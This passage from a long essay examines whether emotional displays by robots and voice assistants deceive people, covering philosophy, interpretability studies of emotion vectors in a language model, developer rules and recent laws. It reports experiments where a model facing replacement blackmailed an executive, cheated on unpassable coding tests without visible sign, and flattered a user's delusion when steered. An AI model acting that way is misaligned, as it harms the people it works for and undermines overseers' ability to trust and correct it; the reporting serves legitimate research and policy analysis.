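Coeckelbergh answers the third assumption by arguing that people always see the world from some perspective. A robot appears as a machine in the laboratory and as a companion at home, and he sees no obvious reason to give one appearance priority. He also finds it paternalistic for philosophers to tell contented owners that their experience is an illusion. However, the two appearances can lead to conflicting predictions, one of which must be wrong. An owner who thinks of the robot as a friend will expect it to stay in touch after she stops paying the subscription, while an owner who thinks of it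 as a product will expect it to switch off.

Coeckelbergh proposes judging emotional displays by whether they suit the social context, not whether they are authentic. A friendly face may be enough for a service robot, while a more personal robot may need emotions that seem deeper. This standard explains why a cheerful greeting bothers few people, but a display can suit its context and still deceive, as when a swindler offers condolences at a funeral. Coeckelbergh himself advises designers who want people's trust to avoid robots that people would call deceptive, at least until values change.

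Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel defend emotional robots on different grounds. As Danaher summarises their view, emotions help people and other agents to coordinate, and an emotional cue is true or false depending on how well it serves that purpose. They add that people respond to such cues immediately, without forming any belief about the robot's mind, so they need not form a false one.

The experiments on automatic reactions to robots support the psychological half of this. But when a robot's slump gets a busy woman to play a game, it coordinates the two of them very effectively, in the company's interest. Some people also come to believe that the robot has the feeling. Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, calls it "partial deception" when someone knows that a robot is a machine but can't help responding as if it were alive. That stretches the word, since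 no false belief is involved, but it does identify a way for a company to influence people who know they have bought a machine.

### Honest anthropomorphism and betrayal

Kaminski and colleagues wanted home robots to "avert their eyes" to protect privacy. Their principle of honest anthropomorphism allows a robot to have human-like features as long as those features don't mislead people about what it can do. Leong and Selinger (2019) built on this principle in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, which classifies the basic types of dishonest anthropomorphism and identifies the harms they can cause.

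The taxonomy draws partly on boundary management theory, which deals with how people control others' access to them. The robot with the hidden camera interferes with this control. When it turns away, people relax because they expect not to be watched, but the camera keeps recording them while they think they have privacy. A voice assistant could do something similar by speaking softly, as if in confidence, while sending the conversation to an advertiser.

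Leong and Selinger want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and where they differ from humans. *Block that metaphor* (2018), a commentary on an early draft, describes a household robot as a projection of its manufacturer into people's personal space. Danaher similarly says that when a robot shows affection, we should ask whose motives it serves. He illustrates this with the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano writes the love letters that another man sends.

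Danaher, though, objects to putting feigned feelings and hidden cameras in the same category. He considers hidden state deception worse because it can be a betrayal. He borrows an account of betrayal from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes "thin" relations, such as a purchase, from "thick" ones, such as friendship. Thick relations are held together by shared memories and a sense of belonging, and they bring duties of loyalty. Danaher thinks a companion robot can enter a thick relation with its user. If it then spies on her for its manufacturer, it betrays her in a way that a website tracking her purchases doesn't.

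He adds that people who regard all such relationships as fake can't easily explain this special harm. That seems wrong. A widow who discovers that her new friend was only after her savings will feel betrayed, even though the friendship was fake from the start, because she trusted him and he exploited that trust.

Sætra doubts that the two kinds of deception can be kept apart. A robot that feigns empathy also conceals that it has none. A robot that rests its chin on its hand before answering looks thoughtful, but it also hides that it had the answer at once. Danaher could reply that a second of pretend thinking is trivial compared with a secret recording. That is true, but it separates the two cases by how much harm they do, as the Sharkeys would.

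### Could false displays damage trust between people?

Most of these arguments concern one person and one robot. Sætra worries more about what happens to a society when false signals become common. He holds people responsible for the deception and compares a robot to a costume that its designer wears at a masquerade.

He describes two ways trust could decline. People could learn to be less trusting, since they tend to trust others at first and withdraw that trust after a betrayal. If robots repeatedly exploit this initial trust, people may become more suspicious in general, including of each other. Whole groups could also change, though more slowly. If companies profit from people's sensitivity to smiles and sad eyes, less sensitive people will be better protected, and over time culture and evolution may favour them.

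Small deceptions can also do harm. Sætra gives the example of a man who always tells his partner that her outfit looks good. She may still trust him in general, but she can no longer rely on his opinion of her outfits. Similarly, a sympathetic voice becomes less informative if every appliance has one.

These are hypotheses, and Sætra calls for research to test them. The learning mechanism works only if people discover that a robot has misled them. Even then, they might learn to distrust robots but go on trusting their friends, much as people discount a salesman's smile but not their sister's. But automatic reactions are hard to confine to one kind of face or voice, so some spillover to people is plausible.

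### Is nothing there?

Turkle and the Sharkeys assume there is no feeling behind the display. That is a safe assumption about a stored animation, but large language models are more complicated. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotion inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, without using the word for the emotion. They then fed the stories back in, recorded the activations and calculated an "emotion vector" for each emotion:

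emotion vector = average activation for that emotion's stories − average activation across all emotions

The researchers also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. To check that the vectors responded to more than emotional vocabulary, they wrote versions of a message from a user who had taken Tylenol, changing only the dose. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active.

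The next step was to find out whether the vectors affected behaviour. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) explains why this needs a separate test: finding information about emotion in a model doesn't prove that changing it will change what the model writes. Sofroniew and colleagues used a technique called steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model is working:

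new activation = old activation + s × N × v

Here v is the emotion vector scaled to length 1, N is the typical size of an activation, and s is the strength of the push.

In one test, the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced. It learned from company emails that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him 22% of the time. With "desperate" added at a strength of 0.05, it did so 72% of the time, and with "calm" added at the same strength, it never did.

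Similar representations exist in other models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked in the expected direction in all nine models tested, the smallest being GPT-2. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found emotional representations that were consistent across datasets and languages. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues identified specific regions of the network that models use to infer emotions from text. However, a model could recognise that a writer is sad without being sad itself.

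Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions" and say it doesn't show that the model feels anything. The vectors also differ from human emotions. The model uses the same ones for the user, for characters in a story and for the assistant it plays. The vectors mostly track the emotion that matters for the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a joke. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state and didn't find convincing evidence of one, although they may have missed one.

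Still, it is no longer adequate to say that nothing is there. Some theories of emotion don't require feeling, and under those theories a state that pushes a model towards blackmail is at least a candidate for an emotion. The vectors change little for Turkle, who is concerned with love that somebody actually feels.

### What a functional emotion would justify showing

A robot's voice and face could be made to respond to its language model's emotion vectors. If the robot then sounded afraid about an overdose, its tone would correspond to a vector that also affects its reply. The display would be accurate in the same way as Kismet's fearful face, but it would give people no reason to believe that the robot feels fear.

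Even an accurate display could mislead people about what to do. The "loving" vector tends to become active as Claude prepares a caring reply. In one experiment, Claude politely disagreed with a user who believed that their paintings predicted the future. When the researchers strengthened the vector, Claude instead encouraged the delusion and suggested painting "with intention". A voice that grew warmer with this vector would sometimes signal flattery, but most listeners would probably take the warmth as a reason to trust the advice.

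The length of a display also matters, because a robot that sulks all afternoon implies a lasting mood, and the evidence supports only brief states that may recur. A robot reading a bedtime story might have an active "angry" vector because the wolf is angry. Its growl would then be a performance and shouldn't continue when it says goodnight. A blush or a pounding heart would be harder to justify, because a language model has no circulation for an emotion to affect.

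A calm voice can be misleading too. Sofroniew and colleagues gave a language model a programming task with tests it couldn't legitimately pass. When they strengthened the model's internal representation of desperation, it cheated more often, sometimes with no sign of emotion in its writing. If a voice assistant sounded serene in that state, this could be hidden state deception. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), argues that it is better for models to express such states than to learn to conceal them. Training a model to suppress emotional language might leave the underlying representation in place and teach the model to mask it.

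This finding also complicates Danaher's claim that behaviour is the best evidence. The desperation was detectable in the model's activations but not in its composed tone. Danaher could fairly reply that cheating is behaviour too, and that anyone who checked the code would have seen it.

All these experiments measured text, and a machine's voice or body may have no connection to the states they found. A speech synthesiser that receives only a sentence and a style label has no access to the language model's activations, and neither does a motion controller that receives only the name of a gesture. The emotion vectors might influence which words, label or gesture the language model chooses, but a developer can override that choice. In GPT-Live, the model under pressure may be the one that reasons, while a different model speaks.

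A single model that produces both words and sound could have a closer link. *Emotions Where Art Thou* leaves for future research whether language and speech share emotional representations.

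## What do developers' rules and the law require now?

Philosophers still disagree about whether it is deceptive to show a feeling that isn't there, but developers and legislators have already written rules relevant to the question. Most of these rules concern what a system states in words, and almost none mention faces, movement or touch. A few cover tone of voice, usually because they use a broad word such as "imply" or "suggesting".

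### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document about the character and conduct the company wants from them. The document generally favors cultivating good judgment over imposing strict rules. This approach could work well for voices, because a model that understands why it shouldn't mislead people doesn't need a separate rule against misleading sighs.

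The constitution's honesty standard covers false impressions that Claude tries to create "through actions" as well as through words, and speaking in a particular tone is presumably an action. A voice assistant built on Claude might greet a returning user with "Hello again" and a catch in its voice. The words are harmless, but the catch suggests that the assistant has missed her. If Claude has no such feeling and is trying to sound as if it does, it is violating the standard.

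A voice may also sound moved only because training rewarded emotional voices, and then it is hard to say that the model is trying to do anything. Anthropic's requirement that Claude be calibrated helps with some of these cases, because it concerns the confidence Claude conveys. For example, a tenant might ask whether he will get his deposit back and hear "You should do" in a bright, certain voice. If the model estimates that his chances are only slightly better than even, the tone is overconfident even though the wording is cautious.

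Claude may appeal to people's emotions, but only in ways that are accurate and relevant. A worried voice reminding a man to take his blood pressure tablet would probably pass this test if he had missed a week of them, since he really is at risk. The same voice would fail if it reminded him to renew his subscription. Even when the worry fits the man's situation, it may give a false impression of the speaker, so the appeal must also follow the rule on false impressions.

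Anthropic's honesty norms for its model Claude apply to sincere assertions but not to performances, in which both sides know that the speaker isn't expressing its own views. Claude can therefore read a frightened character's lines in a shaking voice without deceiving anyone. The exemption may not cover a customer service line that says "I'm sorry to hear that" in a sorrowful voice, because the company that wrote "sound caring" in the system prompt knows that the tone is a performance, but the caller may not.

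In the constitution, Anthropic also says it wants Claude to be able to express any functional emotions it has in appropriate contexts, and it particularly wants to avoid Claude systematically masking its internal states. Claude may still moderate what it shows, as a good professional would. A nurse who keeps her voice steady while she dresses a bad wound isn't deceiving her patient. But if a company gave Claude a voice that could only sound serene, it would be hard to call that professional restraint, because the voice would hide every other state.

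All of this assumes that Claude controls the voice, but some products send Claude's text to separate speech software. The constitution covers Anthropic's mainline Claude models, not another company's speech software. It also tells Claude to respect that operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can make reasonable product decisions without having to justify them. A business could therefore add a mournful voice to Claude's honest words without Claude breaking any of its rules. To prevent this, Anthropic would need to forbid it in its contract with the business.

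### OpenAI's rules for words and for voices

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition illustrated many of its rules with replies marked as compliant or as violations (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a user feels a bit sad and asks how the assistant is doing. OpenAI rejected a reply in which the assistant jokes that cosmic rays have been flipping its bits and getting it down, and labelled it "Pretending to have feelings". OpenAI also rejected a reply that the assistant is a language model and has no feelings, because it is "Not natural or empathetic".

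The approved reply avoids both claims. The assistant says it is "chugging along as always", is sorry the user feels down, and would rather hear about the user.

That wording works in text, but an assistant also has to say it aloud. OpenAI wanted the prosody of a voice to signal "an appropriate level of engagement" and spoken replies to be "contextually emotive, as if they are spoken by a human". A human who says "Sorry that you're feeling down" in an emotive way sounds sad, or at least concerned. The assistant could therefore follow OpenAI's advice on both wording and voice and still sound as if it had a feeling it was not supposed to fake.

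OpenAI judged the written reply by whether it claimed a feeling, but the voice by whether it suited the conversation. The second test is close to the standard that Coeckelbergh proposed for robots. The two tests could be partly reconciled, because engagement isn't an emotion. An assistant could sound engaged without implying a feeling, just as a good receptionist sounds attentive without implying that she is fond of the callers. But an "emotive" voice has to convey more than attention.

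OpenAI's product announcements were consistent with the advice on voice. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company upgraded ChatGPT's voice in June 2025 to pause more realistically and better express "certain emotions including empathy, sarcasm". It warned that the new voice might vary unexpectedly in tone and pitch. A user could easily mistake such a variation for distress, and a rule against pretending would not help because the variation is unintended.

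The 2025 Spec has a section on audio and video conversations, but it contains little about emotion. It covers accents, the length of replies, interruptions and users who test their microphones. The material on video concerns what the user's camera shows, not a face for the assistant. OpenAI treated accents most carefully. An assistant should not change its accent unless the user asks. If it is speaking in an old lady's voice and the user wants more intelligent phrasing, it should keep that voice. No comparable rule requires a sad voice to correspond to anything.

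Each rule in the Spec has a level of authority that determines how firmly a model must follow it. Nobody can override "root" rules. Users and developers can override "user" rules by explicit instruction, and the model can set aside a "guideline" on even a hint. The request for an emotive voice was a guideline, so a user who found the emotion misleading could have asked for a flatter voice.

OpenAI's general honesty rule was at the user level. By default, the assistant was not to mislead anyone by saying something untrue or withholding something important. OpenAI also ruled out white lies. In its example, a man who cheated on his girlfriend asks if she will ever forgive him. The assistant should say that it can't predict her response, not that she is sure to forgive him. But the assistant could say "I can't predict how she'll respond" in a voice so soothing that the man thinks she will forgive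 him. The reasoning behind the ban applies equally to that voice, although OpenAI's examples show only the wording.

OpenAI allowed pleasantries in answer to "How are you?", provided they were neither intended nor likely to make the user think the model was human. This rule does not address the false belief that the model is pleased to hear from the user, which its voice may create even in someone who knows it is software.

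Developers could override the honesty rule because it was only a default. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells an assistant called Fred to deflect if users ask whether it runs on GPT-4. Fred answers that it isn't sure. OpenAI marks this answer as compliant but notes that misleading people this way may break its separate usage policies. A developer who wanted a falsely affectionate voice could presumably have argued that they were free to override the rule too.

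In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section on emotional closeness to its rules, discouraging language or behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. The assistant must not escalate closeness on its own initiative. If a user says they feel lonely, it may offer to talk, but it must not say that it wishes it could hold them or that talking to them makes it happy. The approved offer, "I'm here if you'd like to talk", could sound neighbourly or intimate depending on how the assistant says it. Because the rule concerns what happens to the relationship, an evaluator could apply it to an intimate whisper without first deciding whether the model feels anything.

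The Spec was also less consistent about feelings than the cosmic rays example suggests. In a section headed "Be curious", OpenAI wrote that the assistant "genuinely enjoys the process of getting closer to the truth" and delights in difficult challenges. A text chatbot might follow this instruction just by asking good follow-up questions, but the obvious way for a voice assistant to follow it is to sound delighted.

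### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI revised the Model Spec in December 2025 and again in August 2026, and published the current edition on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says it is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty now means being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. A confident tone that hides uncertainty would clearly fail this standard, but it is less clear whether a sad tone would, because the standard doesn't mention what the model feels.

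OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance, the category that included the 2025 advice on voice. The 2025 examples showed developers what the company would count as pretending to have feelings. A general principle of honesty can still apply to any channel, but developers have to decide for themselves whether an empathetic voice violates it.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions of the spec. "Be curious" used to be a whole section, and he thinks removing such material was a mistake because curiosity and love of humanity aren't matters of style. For spoken products, though, the change removes an awkward instruction to enjoy things. He also found a new note that the model should not get around a prohibition through delegation or indirect action. OpenAI probably had software agents in mind, but on a generous reading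 the note would also stop a model from avoiding the word "sad" in its text and then asking a speech synthesiser to sound tearful.

OpenAI had already set stricter rules for teenagers. In August 2026, it launched a version of ChatGPT for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should not use romantic language with these users, encourage them to depend on it emotionally, or "imply that it has feelings or consciousness".

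Tone is one of the easiest ways to imply a feeling, so the rule, read literally, would prevent ChatGPT from sounding hurt when a fourteen-year-old says goodbye. It might even prevent the warm, emotive delivery that OpenAI requested for all users in 2025. In the same announcement, OpenAI offers teenagers a choice of voices to make the product feel personal "without blurring the line between a useful tool and a human relationship", but doesn't explain how expressive a voice can be before it blurs that line.

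### What a voice model's system card covers

A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks. OpenAI published one for GPT-4o in August 2024, when it was introducing its speech-to-speech voice mode. In a section on anthropomorphism and emotional reliance, OpenAI wrote that human-like audio could increase both. During early testing, some people used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together". The company said these cases seemed harmless but that the effects needed study over longer periods.

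It also noted that the voice might both help and harm the same person. A lonely person could find some comfort in it and then make less effort to see friends. People might also carry habits from ChatGPT into conversations with each other. ChatGPT lets them interrupt whenever they like, which would be rude in a conversation with a person.

These remarks treat an expressive voice as a risk to people's relationships but don't set a standard for when the voice is honest. For the safety tests in the card, OpenAI mostly scored transcripts of the model's speech, and it acknowledged that transcripts miss some properties of audio. A test based only on the transcript would give the same score to "I understand" in a neutral voice and "I understand" with a sob.

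### Standards for designers of robots

Robot makers have had guidance on false displays for longer than makers of voice assistants. In 2010, experts convened by two British research councils, including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), wrote five principles of robotics. The fourth is that robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and that their machine nature should be transparent. The version for general readers explicitly mentions "the illusion of emotions and intent".

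The principle applies to every channel, since a robot's ears can create an illusion of emotion as well as its voice can. Designers may create that illusion but should not use it to exploit people. A robot seal that comforts a woman in a care home could comply, but one that whimpered until she bought an accessory would not. The experts accepted that robot toys can give pleasure and companionship, and wanted owners always to be able to find out what is behind the apparent emotion.

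This leaves out people who aren't vulnerable in any obvious way. The busy woman who gives in when her companion robot slumps is a competent adult. The EPSRC principle protects her only if living with a robot that exploits her sympathy is enough to make her vulnerable.

BS 8611, which the British Standards Institution published in 2016 and revised in 2023, adapts ordinary safety engineering to ethical harms. A designer who assesses a robot arm lists ways it could crush a hand, estimates the risk and reduces it. Designers who follow BS 8611 do the same for ethical hazards, including deception and anthropomorphism. The designers of the slumping robot would have to write down that an owner might think she had hurt it, consider which owners were likely to think so, and perhaps replace the slump with a nod.

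The procedure has the considerable advantage of not depending on a theory of emotion. Its weakness is that the company does the assessment itself. BS 8611 offers guidance and sets no mandatory limits, so a company that values the extra playing time can record the risk as acceptable.

IEEE 7014, a standard published in 2024 by an international association of engineers, comes closest to the subject. It addresses ethical considerations in "emulated empathy" and covers systems that identify, respond to or simulate emotional states, whether they use a voice or a body. It too is voluntary. Customers can require it in contracts and legislators can refer to it, but ignoring it is not in itself illegal.

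### What the law covers

None of the main laws on humanlike AI bans emotional displays for all users. The European Union's AI Act prohibits some harmful manipulation and requires companies to identify AI systems as AI. China has measures on humanlike interactive services, California regulates companion chatbots, and New York has one law on AI companions in general and another on minors.

| Law | Tone of voice | Face, movement and touch | Status in December 2026 |
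|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Covered if it manipulates people and causes significant harm | Covered on the same condition | Applied since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Notice that the system is AI | The same notice, unless it is obvious | Applied since August 2026 |
| China's interim measures | Covered | Not named | In force since July 2026 |
| California's SB 243 | Notice, with no limit on tone | Notice, if the robot converses | In force since January 2026 |
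| New York's 2025 companion law | Regular reminders, with no limit on tone | Reminders, if the robot converses | In force since November 2025 |
| New York's S9051B | Probably covered, for minors | Uncertain, and only if the robot converses | Signed in October 2026, effective January 2027 |

### The European Union

Article 5 of the AI Act bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act does not limit these techniques to language, so a robot's sob or trembling hand could qualify.

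The harm condition excludes most of the displays that worry philosophers. The woman whose robot slumps may play a word game she would otherwise have skipped, but she would lose only twenty minutes by it. The case would be much stronger if a robot's distress persuaded a man to spend his savings on upgrades. A separate part of Article 5 bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again if significant harm results or is likely. Because this part doesn't require deception, it could apply to a robot that looks sad to get a man with dementia to buy things, even if its maker argued that the sadness was in some sense real. Companies that break Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

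Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. A desktop robot with two antennae is obviously a machine, so its developer may not have to tell the owner that it uses AI. When developers do have to give notice, they only have to disclose that the system is AI, not that its sympathetic voice doesn't reflect sympathy. They must also mark synthetic audio in a way that machines can detect, but the mark doesn't change what a listener hears.

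The Act deals more directly with machines that read emotion than with machines that show it. It bans most systems that infer the emotions of employees or students from their faces, voices or other biometric data. Elsewhere, anyone who uses an emotion recognition system must inform the people exposed to it. Some products that show emotion could fall under this duty because they also read it. For example, a call centre's voice assistant that detects anger in a caller's voice and responds more gently may count as an emotion recognition system. The company would then have to tell callers that the assistant was assessing their emotions, but would not have to mention its gentler responses.

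### China

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft interim measures for services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication styles and interact emotionally with people through text, images, audio, video or other means. This description clearly covers tone of voice. It might also cover an expressive robot under "other means", and is more likely to if the robot also speaks.

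China's draft rules focus more on companies' aims than on whether a display is accurate. Providers could not design their products with the goal of replacing people's social relationships, controlling their psychology or making them addicted. They also could not set "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions. They would have to tell users that they are interacting with AI and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

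A ban on emotional traps deals well with the slumping robot. An inspector would only need to decide whether the company used the slump to get the robot's owner to act against her interests, not whether the robot was sad. But a robot that expressed false affection and asked for nothing in return would be harder to fault under the ban. In July 2026, Chinese industry also produced an initiative on companion humanoids, which have the faces and bodies that the measures don't name. Unlike a regulation, the initiative doesn't bind companies.

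### California

California's SB 243 regulates "companion chatbots", AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a person's social needs, for instance by showing human traits and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025. Its core requirements took effect in January 2026, and annual reporting begins in July 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

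An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose this regardless and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. These rules don't limit how the chatbot sounds between reminders.

Whether SB 243 applies can depend on a device's emotional effect. The law exempts stand-alone speakers that act as voice assistants, but only if they neither sustain a relationship with the user nor produce outputs likely to elicit an emotional response. A kitchen speaker that reads the football score in a neutral voice would normally be exempt. If its maker gave it a sorrowful voice that moved people, it could lose the exemption. If it also met the definition of a companion chatbot, the maker would have to give users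 the disclosures but could keep the sorrowful voice.

### New York

New York's earlier law similarly requires companies to remind users of an AI companion every three hours that they are not interacting with a human, as WSHU (2025) reported. Companies must also look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Morrison Foerster puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day. A spoken reminder would satisfy the law, so a companion could deliver it in a voice that sounds hurt. Whether reminders change what people believe is a separate empirical question.

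In October 2026, New York's governor signed the *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (S9051B; New York State Senate, 2026), which bars operators from providing twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature to minors. The first is any feature that generates outputs suggesting that the companion is human, is alive, or "experiences human emotions".

The law's wording seems to cover tone of voice. It applies to systems that people use through "writing or sound", and it refers to "outputs" rather than statements. An output can also suggest something without saying it. If a companion says "Okay, goodbye" to a twelve-year-old in a trembling voice, the voice strongly suggests emotion although the words don't, so a law that covered only words would miss the more effective part of the output.

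A company could answer that the phrase about sound only describes how people talk to the system, and that the legislature was thinking of what companions say. Almost any pleasant voice suggests some emotion, so a strict reading might force companies to use a monotone with children. No court has had to choose between these readings, because the law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The attorney general can issue rules before then, and could settle the matter by distinguishing ordinary friendliness from displays such as crying, pleading or sounding hurt.

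The list also bars operators from providing outputs framed as the companion's own emotional appeals, which would probably cover a robot that begs a child to keep playing. Operators may not provide features that simulate companionship if the attorney general identifies those features by regulation. They also may not deceive minors about the companion's "mechanical and non-sentient nature". For this purpose, an output is deceptive if it has the capacity or tendency to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking" ones. The company's intentions don't matter, as in the Sharkeys' account of deception.

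The law covers robots only in part. A talking robot that runs on a generative model is covered because it has a natural language interface. It is less certain whether its drooping head counts as an "output", since the definition of generative AI refers to images, videos, audio, text and "other digital content". The command that lowers the head is digital, but the movement is physical. A stuffed bear that simulates breathing and a heartbeat but can't converse isn't covered at all, even though a heartbeat strongly suggests life.

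The cases that prompted the bill help explain why it doesn't mention bodies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* quotes one of the bill's sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores, on the need to prevent deaths like that of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that he died by suicide because of his interactions with ChatGPT. Bores acknowledged significant opposition from technology and business groups.

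The law is about minors, but it will also affect adults, because an operator may offer the listed features only to users whose age it has checked by an approved method and who aren't minors. Until the state's rules on age checks take effect, the operator can't simply accept a user's word that they are an adult. An adult who refuses the check would therefore get the version for children. There are exceptions for customer service, for research and technical assistance, and for a business's internal systems. The first two apply only if the system can't respond on other topics, so they could cover a cheerful information robot in a shop but not a general voice assistant.

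The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, the company's profits from it, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on that data. If a trembling goodbye violates the law, a company that plays it to thousands of children could face very large penalties. This would restore some of the deterrent that usually keeps emotional signals honest among people.

The law treats honesty somewhat differently, however, because a company can't defend an emotional display by proving that it is accurate. If a language model had a functional emotion resembling fear, and a robot's voice accurately reflected it, the voice could still suggest to a child that the robot experiences human emotions. Anthropic wants Claude to be able to express such states in appropriate contexts, but a business that used Claude to talk to children in New York might have to prevent the voice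 from expressing them.

The law also has no general exemption for performance. A companion that reads a bedtime story in the voice of a frightened rabbit produces outputs that express fear, and the law refers to characters that are "real or fictional". A sensible court would probably distinguish reading about a rabbit from claiming to be one. That distinction is harder to draw in interactive games, where a child may spend an hour talking to the rabbit directly.

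The law's phrase "non-sentient nature" goes further than OpenAI's position in 2025. If a user asked whether the assistant was conscious, OpenAI wanted it to explain that people disagree about whether AI can have subjective experience, without taking a side. A thirteen-year-old in New York who hears that answer might conclude that the assistant could be sentient. OpenAI would then have to argue that leaving the question open isn't deceptive, even though the law's wording treats companions as non-sentient.

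## How does an expressive synthetic voice change trust and compliance?

Companies that give their products expressive voices and legislators who restrict such voices both assume that tone affects people. To test this, a researcher has to keep the words the same and change only the voice. If a warm voice says "You're doing really well" and a flat one says "You scored 80%", the researcher can't tell whether people responded to the tone or the compliment.

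Many experiments compare a voice with text. They show what happens when a company adds speech to a chatbot, but speech differs from text in more than emotion. A listener can't skim a spoken answer or glance back at it, and will usually guess the speaker's sex and where the accent comes from. A difference in trust or compliance between voice and text is therefore weak evidence about the effect of emotional tone.

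### Sounding certain

People sound more confident when they speak faster and louder, pause less, and let their pitch fall, according to research summarised in *From Delays to Densities* (2024). In *Where's the uh, hesitation?* (2022), Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues tested whether the same kinds of cue work in synthetic speech.

The researchers trained a speech synthesiser on unscripted monologues by one Irish speaker, so that it could say "uh" as naturally as he did. It then spoke eight sentences, such as "I think that's the more accurate version", each with no "uh", with "uh" at the start, and with "uh" in the middle ("the more, uh, accurate version"). The researchers also used three levels of pitch and three speeds, which made 216 recordings. Thirty-five people rated the recordings on a slider from "very hesitant" to "very confident", and the analysis covered 34 of those people.

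The "uh" mattered most, especially in the middle of a sentence. The F statistic, which compares the differences a feature makes with the random variation in the ratings, was 598 for the "uh", 99 for pitch and 52 for speed. The effects broadly added up, so fast, low-pitched speech without an "uh" sounded the most confident, and slow, high-pitched speech with an "uh" in the middle sounded the least confident. The speeds differed only modestly, averaging 3.24 syllables a second in the slow recordings and 3.84 in the fast ones.

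Every sentence began with "I think", so the wording expressed the same doubt throughout. A developer can therefore make an assistant sound surer without changing anything important in the transcript. In discussing agents that express confidence inappropriately, *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023) points out that the answer may still be wrong. The tenant who asks about his deposit might judge his chances better from a reply with an "uh" in it than from a bright, certain "You should do".

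But Kirkland and colleagues asked listeners how confident the speaker sounded, not whether they believed the sentence. People might hear a hesitant speaker as careful and trust them more. The cues also affect impressions other than confidence. *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024) cites research in which a lower pitch made voices seem more competent and trustworthy, while a higher pitch made them seem friendlier and more cooperative. Another study it cites found that slow, high-pitched speech was more persuasive in women's voices and fast, low-pitched speech in men's, so a developer can't assume that lowering the pitch will make everyone comply.

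### A humanlike voice giving medical advice

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, measured whether people changed their diagnoses and confidence after hearing a synthetic voice's recommendation. The 81 participants read descriptions of patients' symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses for each patient and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The voice then recommended a diagnosis, and the participants chose and rated again. Each participant judged eight cases, and the voice agreed with their first choice in four and contradicted it in the other four.

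Each participant heard two voices. The researchers made one with ElevenLabs software, set it for expressive delivery, and added audible breaths and hesitations such as "ähm", the German "um". They made the other with Microsoft software, then lowered its pitch and slowed it slightly so that it sounded flat and mechanical. Apart from the hesitations, both voices gave the same explanations word for word.

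People changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the voice's recommendation contradicted it and 1.2% of the time when the recommendation matched it. A matching recommendation raised their confidence by 0.96 points on average, while a contradictory one lowered it by only 0.09.

How human the voice sounded had no detectable effect on participants' choices, their confidence or the time they took. They noticed the difference and rated the expressive voice as warmer, more natural and more trustworthy, but they didn't follow its advice any more often. The man who took a tablet from a robot, by contrast, complied even though he distrusted it.

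A null result can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to find one. For confidence, no effect is more likely. The gap between agreement and contradiction differed between the two voices by only 0.05 points (95% confidence interval −0.33 to 0.24), so a large effect is improbable. The result for changed diagnoses is much less certain because people hardly ever changed their minds after the voice agreed with them, which left too little data for a precise comparison.

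The hesitations may also have hidden an effect. If "ähm" works in German as "uh" does in English, the expressive voice sounded warmer but less confident, and the two effects on listeners could have cancelled out. Participants did rate the two voices as equally competent. They also found both fairly artificial, so a more natural voice might have had more influence.

Most of the participants were under 35, and they were diagnosing imaginary patients. Someone with chest pain of their own might respond differently to a soothing voice. The researchers also didn't score any diagnosis as correct, so participants who changed their answers might have corrected a mistake or made one, and the experiment can't show whether people relied on either voice appropriately.

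### A smile in the voice

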